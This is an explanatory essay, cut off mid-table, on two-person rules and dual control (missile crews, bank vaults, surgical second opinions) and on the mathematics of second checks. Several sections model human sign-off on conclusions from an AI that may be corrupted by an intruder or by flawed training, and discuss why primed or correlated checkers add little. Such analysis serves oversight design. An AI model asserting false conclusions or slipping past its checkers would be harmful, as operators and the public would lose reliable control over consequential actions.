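# Two-person rules and dual control as precedents for confirming high-stakes AI decisions

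## What two-person rules are and how they work at missile bases, banks and hospitals

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in a specified act, so that neither can carry it out alone. Armed forces apply such rules to nuclear weapons. Banks call the rule dual control and require two people to act together to open a vault or release a large payment. Under the looser four-eyes principle, which banks also call maker-checker, one person prepares a decision and another approves it. Hospitals ask two nurses to check certain drugs before one of them gives the dose, and patients ask a second surgeon whether the first was right to advise an operation.

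These rules bear on the newer question of who must agree before people act on an AI system's conclusion. Suppose an AI system that monitors a power network concludes that an intruder controls part of it, and that the operators should cut off a city to stop the damage spreading. One proposal is to require a person's sign-off, a recorded approval without which nobody may act on the AI's conclusion. Another is to require a second AI system to agree. Both proposals borrow from older rules, which check quite different things.

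### A Minuteman launch crew

The Minuteman is an American nuclear missile kept in an underground silo. Since the early 1960s, crews of two Air Force officers have staffed buried launch control centres, with each centre responsible for ten missiles.

The two-person rule applies even before a launch order arrives. Nobody may enter the capsule alone. According to the National Park Service's *Missileers*, each officer starting a shift puts a personal padlock on the metal box that holds the launch keys, so neither can open it without the other.

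The President can order a nuclear launch without anyone's consent. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) describes the next steps. Staff in the Pentagon war room challenge the President to prove his identity with a special code. If the code matches, they send the launch crews a message shorter than a tweet, which contains the war plan, the time to begin, a code that unlocks the weapons and a sealed authentication code.

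In the launch centre, an alarm sounds and the message comes over a speaker. The two officers remove their padlocks, take out their authentication codes, which crews call "cookies", and compare them with the code in the message. Both must agree that the codes match. They strap themselves into their chairs, the deputy flips a row of arming switches and (in later versions) sets the unlock code on a panel, and the commander counts down. They then turn their keys together. The key switches are 12 feet apart, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, so one person cannot turn both.

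The paired key turn counts as only one "launch vote", and a launch needs a second vote from another crew or an airborne command post. Wiese reports in *The myth of the big red button* that several launch centres can also override one that tries to block an authorised launch.

Any confirmation rule trades off two errors, acting when one should not (the wrongful act) and failing to act when one should (the missed act). A second launch key makes the wrongful act less likely but the missed act more likely, because either officer can now stop a launch. The Air Force cares about both errors. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) describes this tension as the "always/never" dilemma, a term it takes from the political scientist Peter Feaver, which means that the weapons should always launch on a legitimate order and never without one.

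The officers use the codes to authenticate an order or request, which means checking that it is genuine, not that it is wise or rests on true beliefs. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* gives a toy example. A commander and a subordinate secretly agree that every valid order will be a three-digit number that leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 337. An even number means "attack Russia" and an odd one means "attack China". So 686 is a valid order to attack Russia, because 686 = 2 × 337 + 12, and 349 is a valid order to attack China, because 349 = 337 + 12. An enemy who knows the scheme but not the secret has about a 1 in 337 chance of forging a valid order. The subordinate who does the division learns only that the sender knew the secret, not whether the commander has seen a real attack or misread a radar screen.

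Real launch codes are far stronger, but they also serve to show who sent the order. Blair writes that if the codes match, the crews assume the order came from the President. He estimates that their whole checklist takes a little more than a minute, and it has no step for asking why the order was given.

### A bank vault and a bank payment

In the simplest form of dual control, one employee knows the first half of a vault combination and another knows the second half.

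If two employees each know half the digits of a six-digit combination, either one has only a thousand possible values left to try, instead of a million. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a better method, which banks use for the keys that protect cash machines. Each person holds a number, and the two numbers add up to the key. For a six-digit key *K*, someone picks a random number *A* between 0 and 999,999 for the first employee and gives the second *B* = *K* − *A*, adding a million if the result is negative. Either number alone is compatible with every possible *K*, so a dishonest employee acting alone still has a million values to try.

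A secret split between two people can't be recovered if one of them is ill. In 1979 the cryptographers Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently solved this problem by giving shares of the secret to a larger group. When two people are required, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses a vertical axis, and each member of the group holds one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but one point alone leaves every height possible. The method also works when more people are required. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written at the American weapons laboratory Sandia, gives the example of a secret divided into twenty shares, where any eight recover it and seven reveal nothing.

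With a payment, by contrast, the second person has something to check. One employee, the maker, enters the payee, the account and the amount. The bank's software holds the payment until a second employee, the checker, uses a separate login to compare it with the invoice or the customer's instruction and either releases it or sends it back. American bank examiners call this segregation of duties. Its purpose, according to their manual as quoted by Pedersen, is for a second employee to verify that the first one's work is "properly authorized, recorded, and settled". That does not include checking whether a fraudster has tricked the customer into paying. A checker who compares the amount with an invoice does test a small part of the facts behind the payment, but the maker often supplied the invoice.

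The second person's position can matter as much as what they check. Pedersen describes a routine that a security consultant recommends for opening a credit union in the morning. One employee goes in alone and locks the door while a colleague watches from outside, with a phone line open between them. The colleague enters only after the first employee has looked around, come out to give an all-clear sign and gone back in. If a robber is waiting inside, he catches one person who cannot open the vault alone, and the other calls the police. If both employees had walked in together, the robber would have had both halves of the combination. The routine guards against the physical counterpart of a common-mode error, a single fault that makes both checkers fail together.

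### A second surgical opinion

Second opinions follow a less fixed procedure, which varies between countries and hospitals. Suppose a surgeon recommends spinal surgery to a patient. The patient takes the scans and records to another surgeon, who asks about the symptoms, examines the patient, reads the scans and may order new ones. The second surgeon then decides whether the diagnosis is right and, if so, whether surgery would help more than physiotherapy or waiting.

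A second surgeon's opinion is usually not binding. The patient can choose either way regardless of the advice, and the first surgeon can still operate if the patient consents. Some health insurers have refused to pay for certain operations until the patient has seen a second surgeon, which makes the consultation compulsory but can still leave the choice with the patient. The second surgeon therefore lacks the veto that a launch officer has when he can withhold his key.

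The surgeon examines the patient, which makes corroboration possible. Corroboration is support for a conclusion from a source whose errors do not depend on those of the first source. If two surgeons agree because both relied on the same mislabelled scan, they have made a common-mode error, and their agreement does not corroborate the conclusion.

What the second surgeon sees first therefore matters a great deal. A check is independent (or blinded) if the checker reaches an answer without seeing the first one, and primed if the checker has already seen it. A surgeon who reads "recommend fusion" in the referral letter before looking at the scans is making a primed check, as is a bank employee who looks at a completed payment and presses "release".

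Software engineers have tried to build independence into the procedure. Pedersen describes a system by Potter, Bellovin and Nieh in which a second computer administrator has to make the same change separately, rather than approve a colleague's change. If the two versions differ, the system discards the change. To test it, the researchers asked users to plant a back door (a hidden way in) without telling them what kind. The users chose different kinds and put them in different places, so the system caught every one. The test provides little evidence about two administrators who plan a back door together, and Pedersen points out that the system alone would not stop them.

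### Where the rules came from

The two-person rule is older than nuclear weapons. A London railway company was sending gold to Paris in safes with two locks about a century before the nuclear version, which the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental* dates to the late 1950s. Many people still assume that the rule began with nuclear weapons. Pedersen quotes a security researcher who traces the idea to the Cold War, and films about missile crews have made the two keys familiar.

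Those safes are famous because of a robbery. The South Eastern Railway carried bullion from London to Folkestone in iron safes with Chubb locks, and trusted staff held the keys in London, in Folkestone and on the Channel steamers. In 1854 a professional criminal, Edward Agar, and a dismissed railway employee, William Pierce, set out to copy both keys. Willmore (2025), in *The Bullion Robbery on the South–Eastern Railway*, transcribes the trial reports in *The Times*, which include the prosecution's account of how they did it. The company had sent the locks back to Chubb for alteration, and William Tester, the clerk who handled the correspondence, brought Agar the new keys for long enough to press one in wax. To find the other, Agar sent himself a box of gold worth £200 and watched a Folkestone clerk take the safe key from a cupboard. He and Pierce returned when a boat train was due. While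 the clerks were out meeting it, Pierce entered the empty office, opened the cupboard with the key left in its door, and took the safe key, which he put back after Agar had made an impression.

On 15 May 1855, with the help of the train's guard, the gang took gold worth £12,000 and left lead shot in its place. The locks worked, but insiders had given the gang access, and staff had been careless with a cupboard that held a safe key.

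The safes are a doubtful example of two-person control, though Pedersen treats them as an early case. Pedersen himself says the company gave a set of both keys to each of three custodians, and the British Transport Police record that the captain's keys opened the safes at Boulogne. The two locks kept the guard out while the train was moving, but one man could apparently open the safes at either end of the journey.

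A clearer source is a report on safe deposit boxes that a committee of the American Bankers' Association presented in September 1904. The committee was worried about lawsuits. After someone emptied a customer's box, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania had ruled against the deposit company in 1878 because it had not taken ordinary care. Companies now had to be able to show that they had not been negligent if a customer claimed that jewels were missing. The committee complained of attendants "handling both keys, the boxholder at times not even within sight". It recommended that companies keep no key to a rented box, that two people be present whenever staff opened or closed the vault, and that attendants put boxes back only in front of the renter. Pedersen thinks liability drove these proposals more than protection for its own sake. The second person was there partly as a witness. By 1914 the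 National Safe Deposit Company was telling the courts that only the customer and the company acting together could open one of its boxes.

The nuclear rule came from a different fear, that one officer might go mad or an ally might seize a weapon. Fred Iklé of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, proposed putting locks on the weapons in October 1958, as Wellerstein and Kelly (2018) record in *Ikle (RAND), "On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation"*. President Kennedy adopted the idea for American weapons in NATO commands in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), dated 6 June. The memorandum came four months before the Cuban missile crisis, so *Nuclear Command and Control* is wrong to present it as a response to the crisis.

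The locks needed a preset number, and the number could sit at any level of command. This divided control between the unit that had the weapon and a headquarters that had the number, where a pair of keys divides it between two people in one room. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible aims for such a lock in the paper attached to the memorandum:

- to safeguard weapons against "an individual psychotic";
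- to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
- to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces under high tension or in combat;
- to make sure that a weapon would be useless to anyone who seized it by force.

All four concern who can fire the weapon. None concerns a lawful order that rests on a mistake.

### Misuse, authenticity and truth

Second confirmations can thus serve at least three separate purposes: preventing one person from misusing a power, authenticating an order, and testing whether the conclusion behind the act is true.

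A missile crew checks that a launch is authorised and follows procedure, but does not judge whether it is justified. Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, quotes the Air Force's goal that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". "Incorrect" here must mean contrary to procedure, since a crew cannot know whether the war is real. Lewis and Tertrais distinguish the President's authority to order a launch from the physical ability to carry it out. The two-person rule divides that ability, which makes it more likely that the weapons will be launched only on his order. The American conditions for a warhead to detonate also do not include a good reason to fire. *Nuclear Command and Control* lists them as authorisation, environment and intent: the President has released the weapon, the weapon's sensors have detected the forces of flight, and the commanding officer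 has given an unmistakable command.

Submarine captains may be an exception. Lewis and Tertrais cite reports that captains would be expected to make contact if a launch order arrived unexpectedly, and at least one has indicated that he would insist on a justification. That would test the decision to launch, but it depends on one officer's character. Even proposals for reform tend to add more authentication. Blair discusses a plan under which the defence secretary would confirm that a first-use order came from the President and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. The secretary would be authenticating the order again. The attorney general would be checking more than that, but Blair doubts that this official would really examine the order before approving it unless firm legal guidelines were drawn up in advance.

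The second surgeon does the third job but little of the other two. Nobody asks this surgeon to prove that the first one really signed the letter, and a surgeon who wants to perform needless operations can still do so on any patient who never seeks a second opinion. Bank payments fall between the surgeons and the missile crew, but are closer to the missile crew.

An AI's conclusion about the power network mostly needs the kind of check the surgeon provides. Operators should still know that the message came from their own system and not from an intruder, and no single employee should be able to cut off a city and blame the software. But if an intruder has fed false readings to the AI's sensors, or the AI learned something false in training, it will send a genuine message through the proper channel to people entitled to act on it. Two operators who behave like a launch crew will agree that the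 message is authentic and cut the city's power without checking whether the AI's conclusion is true.

To catch that error, somebody has to go back to the evidence, preferably evidence that did not come through the same sensors. They also need the power to stop the act, which the launch officer has but the second surgeon usually lacks. Even with both the evidence and a veto, they may not use either. People tend to put less effort into a task when someone else shares it, which psychologists call social loafing, and to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which they call automation bias. An operator who signs off an AI's conclusion is at risk of both. Even a diligent operator can catch only the errors that he or she does not share with the AI.

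## What theory says a second check can and cannot do

A second checker helps only by catching errors the first misses, so the benefit depends on how often both miss the same error. Suppose each checker misses a share *p* of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss a given error with probability *p*². But two nurses at the end of the same night shift, or two operators reading the same faulty gauge, will tend to miss the same things. The correlation *ρ* measures this tendency, from 0 if the misses are independent to 1 if both people miss exactly the same errors.

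To derive the general formula, score each checker 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both miss, so the average of that product is the probability that both miss. By the definition of correlation, this average equals *p*² plus *ρ* times the product of the two standard deviations. Each standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so

P(both miss) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

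If each person misses 30% of errors (*p* = 0.3), one person alone catches 70%. If their misses are uncorrelated (*ρ* = 0), two people both miss 9% and together catch 91%. If *ρ* = 0.5, they both miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195, or 19.5%, and catch 80.5%. The correlation halves the second person's contribution, from 21 percentage points to 10.5. Once one person has missed an error, the chance that the other misses it too is *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*), which is 65% here instead of the 30% it would be without correlation.

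This calculation also assumes that people check as carefully in pairs as they do alone. Laboratory experiments have measured how much they slacken, and the formula gives the point at which slackening would cancel the benefit. Two independent checkers do worse than one careful person, who misses 30% of errors, only if each misses more than about 55%, because 0.55² is roughly 0.3. Pairs can therefore slacken considerably before the second check stops helping, but the limit falls to about 42% if *ρ* = 0.5, because the two people then tend to miss the same errors.

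### The price in missed acts

Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, worked out the trade-off between wrongful and missed acts for organisations that choose among investment projects. They call an organisation a hierarchy if two people must both approve a project, and a polyarchy if either can approve it alone. Each person approves a good project with probability *p*₁ and a bad one with the smaller probability *p*₂. A hierarchy therefore accepts good projects with probability *p*₁² and bad ones with *p*₂², while a polyarchy accepts them with probabilities *p*₁(2 − *p*₁) and *p*₂(2 − *p*₂).

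Suppose operators of a power network review proposals to cut off a district, and each operator approves 90% of the justified proposals and 10% of the unjustified ones. If their errors are independent, the possible rules give these results:

| Who must approve | Wrongful acts (unjustified proposals that go ahead) | Missed acts (justified proposals that fail) |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 10% |
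| Both of two people | 1% | 19% |
| Either of two people | 19% | 1% |
| Any two of three people | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Both members of at least one of two pairs | 2.0% | 3.6% |

Requiring both approvals cuts wrongful acts by a factor of ten and nearly doubles missed acts. Whether that is worth it depends on the stakes. Let *α* be the share of proposals that are good, *x*₁ the gain from a good one and *x*₂ the loss from a bad one. Sah and Stiglitz show that the hierarchy does better than the polyarchy when

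*αx*₁*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) < (1 − *α*)*x*₂*p*₂(1 − *p*₂).

The left side is the expected gain lost on good projects that one person approves and the other rejects. The right side is the expected loss avoided on bad projects where the two disagree. The same inequality determines whether to add a second approver to a single decision-maker, since a veto changes the outcome only when the two disagree.

Sah and Stiglitz turn this into a practical test. A second review has value if an organisation would want to stop after one yes and one no; otherwise it is pointless. With the operators' error rates, *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) and *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) are both 0.09 and cancel out. If one proposal in ten is justified, the second approval is therefore worthwhile unless a justified cut-off does more than nine times as much good as a wrongful one does harm.

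In an earlier working paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) judged the conditions that favour polyarchies "more plausible". They were considering economic projects in general, few of which could do as much harm as a city-wide blackout. In their model, a second review is more valuable when bad projects are more common or cause larger losses.

The last two rows of the table show that an organisation can reduce both errors at once by adding people. Sah and Stiglitz prove that enough layers of this kind produce perfect screening, provided that the reviewers' decisions are better than random. Cost is the only limit on adding layers. But the formulas multiply the reviewers' probabilities, which is correct only if their errors are independent. Adding layers will not remove an error that every reviewer shares.

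Sah and Stiglitz acknowledge that the simple model also leaves out the delay each extra layer adds to a decision. If an intruder is spreading through the power network, a justified cut-off does less good the longer the second operator takes to read the file.

### When the AI itself may be corrupted

Now suppose the proposal comes from an AI whose beliefs may be corrupted. With probability *c*, the AI is corrupted so that it will assert its conclusion whether or not the conclusion is true. How confident should an operator be in the conclusion when the AI asserts it?

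This is easiest to work out with Bayes' rule in odds form. A probability of 1 in 10,000 means odds of 1 to 9,999. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the conclusion is true divided by its probability if the conclusion is false. The AI asserts the conclusion with probability at most 1 if the conclusion is true, and at least *c* if it is false, because a corrupted AI always asserts it. So the assertion can multiply the odds by at most 1/*c*.

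More exactly, let a sound AI assert the conclusion with probability *h* when it is true (the hit rate) and *f* when it is false (the false-alarm rate). The likelihood ratio is then

(*c* + (1 − *c*)*h*) / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*f*).

Suppose the prior probability of an intrusion is 1 in 10,000 and *c* = 0.01. Suppose also that a sound AI never misses an intrusion (*h* = 1) and raises a false alarm only once in 10,000 cases (*f* = 0.0001). The ratio is then 1/0.010099, or about 99, and the posterior probability (the probability after the AI's assertion) is about 1%.

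If the operator were certain that the AI was sound, the same assertion would bring the probability to about 50%. A 1% chance that the AI is corrupted lowers that to 0.98%. Improving the sound AI would barely help, since reducing *f* to zero would raise the posterior only to 0.99%. A report of extreme confidence from the AI wouldn't help either, because a corrupted AI could report the same.

The right kind of second check can help a great deal. Suppose a blinded checker, using evidence that the corruption has not touched, detects 90% of real intrusions and raises a false alarm in 5% of other cases. A "yes" then multiplies the odds of an intrusion by 0.9/0.05 = 18, which raises the probability from about 1% to about 15%. A "no" multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.95, which lowers the probability to about 0.1%.

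A primed checker with the same skill may add almost nothing. Suppose this person follows the AI 80% of the time and does a real check otherwise. If the intrusion is real, the checker agrees with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. If it is a false alarm, the checker still agrees with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.81. The agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.21 and leaves the probability of a real intrusion near 1.2%, yet the log would show the same signature as it would for an unprimed checker.

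Two independent blinded checkers who both say yes would raise the posterior to about 76%, and three would raise it to about 98%, but only if they do not share the AI's corruption. Suppose there is a 0.005 probability, half the AI's total probability of corruption, that the AI is corrupted in a way that also falsifies everything the checkers look at. Then unanimous agreement can multiply the odds by at most 1/0.005 = 200, and the posterior cannot exceed 2%, even with a hundred checkers. If the extra checkers are other AI systems, correlated errors between models cause the same problem.

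The figure *c* = 0.01 is a harsher assumption than it may look, because it is the chance that something is wrong with the AI that would produce this particular conclusion, not the chance that anything is wrong with it. If the AI is corrupted with probability 0.01 but only one corruption in a hundred would lead it to report an intrusion, the posterior probability of an intrusion after it reports one is about 33%. The case for a second check is strongest where somebody would want the AI to reach exactly this conclusion, because an attacker does not choose false beliefs at random.

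Courts face a similar problem, since a ruler can bribe or threaten judges. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* models a Talmudic rule under which a court of at least twenty-three judges acquits the accused if every judge votes to convict. In the model, the judges of a free court vote independently, while the judges of a captured court all vote to convict. If the probability of capture is *λ*, a unanimous vote to convict can multiply the odds of guilt by at most 1/*λ*, the same limit as for the corrupted AI.

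A guilty verdict with one dissenter can be much stronger evidence than a unanimous one. Suppose each free judge is right 70% of the time and there is a 1% chance that the court has been captured, in which case every judge votes to convict. Twenty-three free judges would unanimously convict a guilty person less than once in 3,000 trials, so a 23–0 vote almost certainly comes from a captured court and multiplies the odds of guilt by only 1.03. A 22–1 vote can only come from a free court, and it multiplies the odds by more than 50 million.

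That extreme contrast assumes that capture always produces unanimity. A ruler who knew the rule could tell one judge to dissent. Dewan considers partial capture and argues that forcing any verdict short of unanimity is harder for the ruler, but dissent may be easy to stage among copies of a computer program. The result also needs at least three judges. With two equally good judges, a split vote doesn't change the odds, so agreement is never weaker evidence than disagreement. An operator who agrees with an AI should give the agreement less weight because of possible corruption, but has no reason to treat it as evidence against the conclusion.

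### A checker who is less accurate than the AI

A person who is less accurate than the AI can still provide a useful check, though one might object that they would add nothing and mostly overrule it wrongly. In the example, a sound AI gives one false alarm in 10,000 cases and the person gives one in 20, yet the person's agreement raises the probability of an intrusion fifteenfold. The AI's low false-alarm rate applies only if the AI is sound, and when it reaches such an unlikely conclusion, the main worry is that it has been corrupted. The person's agreement helps because their errors, though more frequent, have a different source.

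Under the test of split decisions, acting after the AI's assertion and the checker's "yes" is worthwhile if the benefit of a justified cut-off is more than 5.6 times the harm of a wrongful one. After a "no", it is worthwhile only if the ratio exceeds about 960. Between these values, the operators should act only if the checker agrees, so the checker changes the right decision over a wide range of stakes even though it is less accurate than the AI.

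The objection is sound under other conditions. If the AI is certainly not corrupted and the probability of an intrusion was already 50%, the AI's assertion raises it to 99.99%. A "no" from the human would lower that to 99.9%. Giving this person a veto would be a mistake unless a wrongful cut-off did over a thousand times as much harm as a justified one prevented. A veto is also useless if the person approves true and false conclusions equally often, because it then blocks actions at random.

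A checker's overall accuracy may also be misleading because what matters is their accuracy on cases where the AI has asserted its conclusion. If the readings that fooled the AI would fool an expert too, a false-alarm rate of 5% on ordinary cases could become 50% on these, and a "yes" would multiply the odds that the conclusion is correct by 1.8 instead of 18. An organisation that wants to know whether its checkers add anything has to test them on cases that have fooled the AI.

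### Vetoes and the checker's own reasoning

The number of people with the power to act matters even if all of them are honest. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which anyone can take a step that affects everybody. It mentions Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same and did not, but it took only one person who thought it harmless.

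Bostrom and colleagues model *N* people who want to act only if the true value of an act, *V*, is positive. Each sees *V* plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. If *V* = −1, one person wrongly sees a positive value about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of *N* people does so is 1 − 0.84^*N*, which is about 29% for two people and 50% for four. The group acts too often because the most optimistic member decides for everyone, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

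Requiring everyone's approval removes this curse but lets the most pessimistic member decide. If two people must both agree, they take the harmful act only 2.5% of the time, but when the act is good, with *V* = +1, at least one of them blocks it 29% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as the same problem in reverse and give the permanent members of the UN Security Council as an example. In their five-person comparison, a majority vote does well across the range of *V*.

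Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people hold back from acting or vetoing alone, whether by sharing their evidence, deferring to a vote or an institution, or adjusting their own threshold. On certain assumptions about how good and bad acts are distributed, two people who can each act alone should do so only if they estimate the act's value at more than 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour the principle. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* gives this concession more weight than Bostrom and colleagues do. They say only that it is unclear whether conformity would have helped, and that unilateral successes may be easier to remember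 than failures.

By symmetry, the threshold result implies that each of two approvers should block an act only if it looks worse than −0.54, and so should approve some acts that seem mildly harmful. This is because a veto makes a difference only when the other person has approved, and that approval is evidence in favour of the act.

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that similar reasoning can make juries that must be unanimous less reliable. Suppose each of twelve jurors gets the right impression of the evidence 80% of the time, so that each honest vote to convict multiplies the odds of guilt by 4. A juror who privately thinks the defendant innocent reasons that one vote matters only if the other eleven all vote to convict. Eleven honest votes would multiply the odds by 4¹¹, and the juror's own doubt would divide them by 4, leaving a factor of about a million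 in favour of guilt. The juror therefore votes to convict. But if every juror reasons this way, the eleven votes no longer provide such strong evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that a unanimity rule may then lead juries to convict the innocent and acquit the guilty at high rates, and that the chance of convicting an innocent person may rise with the size of the jury.

People do seem to reason along these lines. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six people made jury-like decisions. Under a unanimity rule, a large fraction of them voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their private information pointed to innocence. The theory predicted individual votes well but group decisions less well. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) had already found that the problem can disappear once the model allows for mistrials and for jurors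 who talk to each other. Under general conditions, jurors can then do best by voting sincerely, and a unanimity rule outperforms any other.

The jury problem mainly affects large groups, so it matters less for a two-person rule. With two equally good checkers, the other person's "yes" multiplies by 4 the odds that the act is justified, and one's own "no" divides them by 4, which leaves the odds where they began. If the act is dangerous and rarely justified, the right response is still to refuse.

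A second check can lose its value when a person checks an AI with a much better record. If the operator thinks the AI is sound, they will believe that its alarm multiplies the odds of a real problem by 10,000, while their own negative finding divides those odds by only 9.5. Signing off can therefore seem reasonable even after a careful check that found nothing. The sign-off then hides the operator's negative finding, the one finding that would have been useful if the AI was corrupted. Hiding the AI's answer from the operator does not entirely prevent this, because they can guess that a request for sign-off means the AI raised an alarm. It is safer to ask the checker "what did you find?" than "should we act?", and to combine their finding with the AI's conclusion afterwards.

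### When more people make a system less safe

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could backfire. His paper *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) gives three reasons why redundancy, or adding spare components in case one fails, can increase the risk it is meant to reduce.

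Sagan gives three reasons why adding guards can reduce security. The first is common-mode error. An aircraft with four engines is less likely to lose all its power than one with two, but it has twice as many engines that could catch fire and destroy the plane. Each extra guard similarly raises the chance that at least one is working for the terrorists. The second is social shirking, his term for social loafing, among the guards. The third is overcompensation, in which managers feel safer and take on more risk. If a second checker cuts the share of errors that get through from 30% to 9%, an organisation that then allows four times as many dangerous acts will let more errors through than before.

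Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that these effects are possible but that nobody had public data on their size. Sagan's illustration of shirking starts with a guard who is 75% effective and subtracts 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness for each guard added. With six guards, nobody does anything. Bunn thought it more plausible that each addition multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. If the guards otherwise succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one stops an attack is as follows:

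| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | nearly 100% |

The disagreement is about adding a fourth or sixth guard. Adding a second improves security under every assumption in the table, even Sagan's. This result supports two-person rules more strongly than either author says, but only as protection against shirking. The result does not cover the case where the second guard is a traitor.

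Bunn also gave reasons why extra guards might make each one more effective. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to lose, but a larger force might stand and fight. It would also have enough people for a two-person rule on critical tasks, which limits what any traitor can do alone. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers could be disastrous, but one among twenty might hardly matter. Bunn wanted data from exercises with mock attackers to settle the question. Such exercises would tend to understate shirking, because the guards know they are being tested.

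Economic theory gives a condition for when shirking outweighs the benefit of extra people. Suppose each of *n* people fails with probability *q*, and the system fails only if all of them do. The system then fails with probability *q*ⁿ. Each person increases their effort until the burden of a little more outweighs the protection it adds. As the group grows, everyone slackens and *q* rises. The paper *Redundancy and Reliability* finds that the system still becomes more reliable only if this marginal burden falls more than proportionally as *q* rises. Slackening a little must bring enough relief that people slacken no further. If checking remains nearly as tiresome when done badly, people will keep slackening, and the larger group can be less reliable than the smaller one.

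In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's three mechanisms on a computer. The simulated site needs the equivalent of ten fully effective guards and starts with eight, and its managers hire more whenever security seems too low. In the conference version, Ghaffarzadegan assumed that supervisors could properly watch only ten guards. Beyond that number, terrorists found it easier to infiltrate the force. Security rose at first, then fell before it reached the target, and the managers responded by hiring still more guards.

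In the simulation, shirking alone caused waste but did not make security collapse. When the site had twice as many guards as it needed, each was 55% effective, so twenty guards did the work of eleven. Combined with infiltration, shirking made the collapse worse, because managers hired more people to make up for the lost effort. Overcompensation on its own did not lower security, but it left the site more exposed to infiltration. When Ghaffarzadegan let supervision grow along with the guard force, the collapse disappeared. These results depend on invented numbers, and the model never let a guard's effectiveness fall below 55%, so shirking could hardly destroy security. Still, the simulation shows how the mechanisms can make each other worse, which Sagan's separate examples do not show.

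Aviation provides a real case in which a second person may have added risk. On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight waited for the captain to leave the cockpit, locked the door and flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The captain could not get back in because airlines had reinforced cockpit doors after 2001 to keep hijackers out. Within days the European aviation safety agency recommended that two authorised people stay in the cockpit at all times, so a flight attendant would go in when one pilot went to the toilet. Pedersen's survey of industries that use two-person control includes civil aviation.

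In 2016 the agency relaxed its advice and let airlines decide from their own risk assessments, and Lufthansa and other German airlines dropped the rule the following year. Critics had argued that the door stayed open longer at each changeover, which gave a hijacker more time, and that the rule put many more employees within reach of the controls. Let *a* be the chance that a pilot left alone would try to crash the plane, *s* the chance that an attendant would prevent it, and *b* the chance of an attack that the changeovers make possible. The rule makes flying safer only if *a* × *s* is greater than *b*. Both *a* × *s* and *b* are so small that no airline could estimate them well from its own flights.

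Unlike a second launch officer, the attendant has no key to withhold and can at best open the door for the captain or struggle with the pilot. The attendant can also do harm alone, which a launch officer cannot. The same distinction applies to an operator who signs off an AI's proposals. An intruder who steals the operator's login cannot cut off the city with it alone if it can only release or reject proposals. But if the login also lets the operator act without a proposal, every operator the company adds is another person an intruder could bribe, threaten or impersonate.

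## Laboratory experiments on people who check in pairs

Experimenters can measure how often two people miss the same errors and how much less careful each person is because the other is there, neither of which can be worked out from theory. They plant the errors themselves, so they know which ones each person missed. They also randomly assign people to work alone or with a partner, so pairs cannot look better merely because careful people choose to double-check.

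### Nurses and planted medication errors

In a trial published in March 2026, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave drugs in 41 simulated two-hour sessions. In each session, two nurses worked together under each of two rules. Under single-checking, one nurse checked the dose. Under independent double-checking, each nurse separately checked the "five rights" (the right patient, drug, dose, route and time). The researchers randomised the order of the rules and the sets of drugs. Over 1,160 doses, the nurses had 640 chances to detect an error.

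Nurses working alone detected 66.3% of the errors, and pairs detected 77.7%. If the two nurses' misses had been independent, pairs would have missed 0.337² = 11.4% of errors and detected about 89%. For the actual miss rate of 22.3%, the correlation formula gives *ρ* = (0.223 − 0.114)/(0.337 × 0.663), or about 0.49. The second nurse therefore added about half as many detections as an independent checker would have.

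The average hides a large difference between experienced nurses and those with less than five years of clinical experience:

| Nurses | Detected alone | Detected in pairs | Expected from independent pairs | Implied *ρ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% | 0.49 |
| Experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% | 0.17 |
| Early-career | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% | above 1 |

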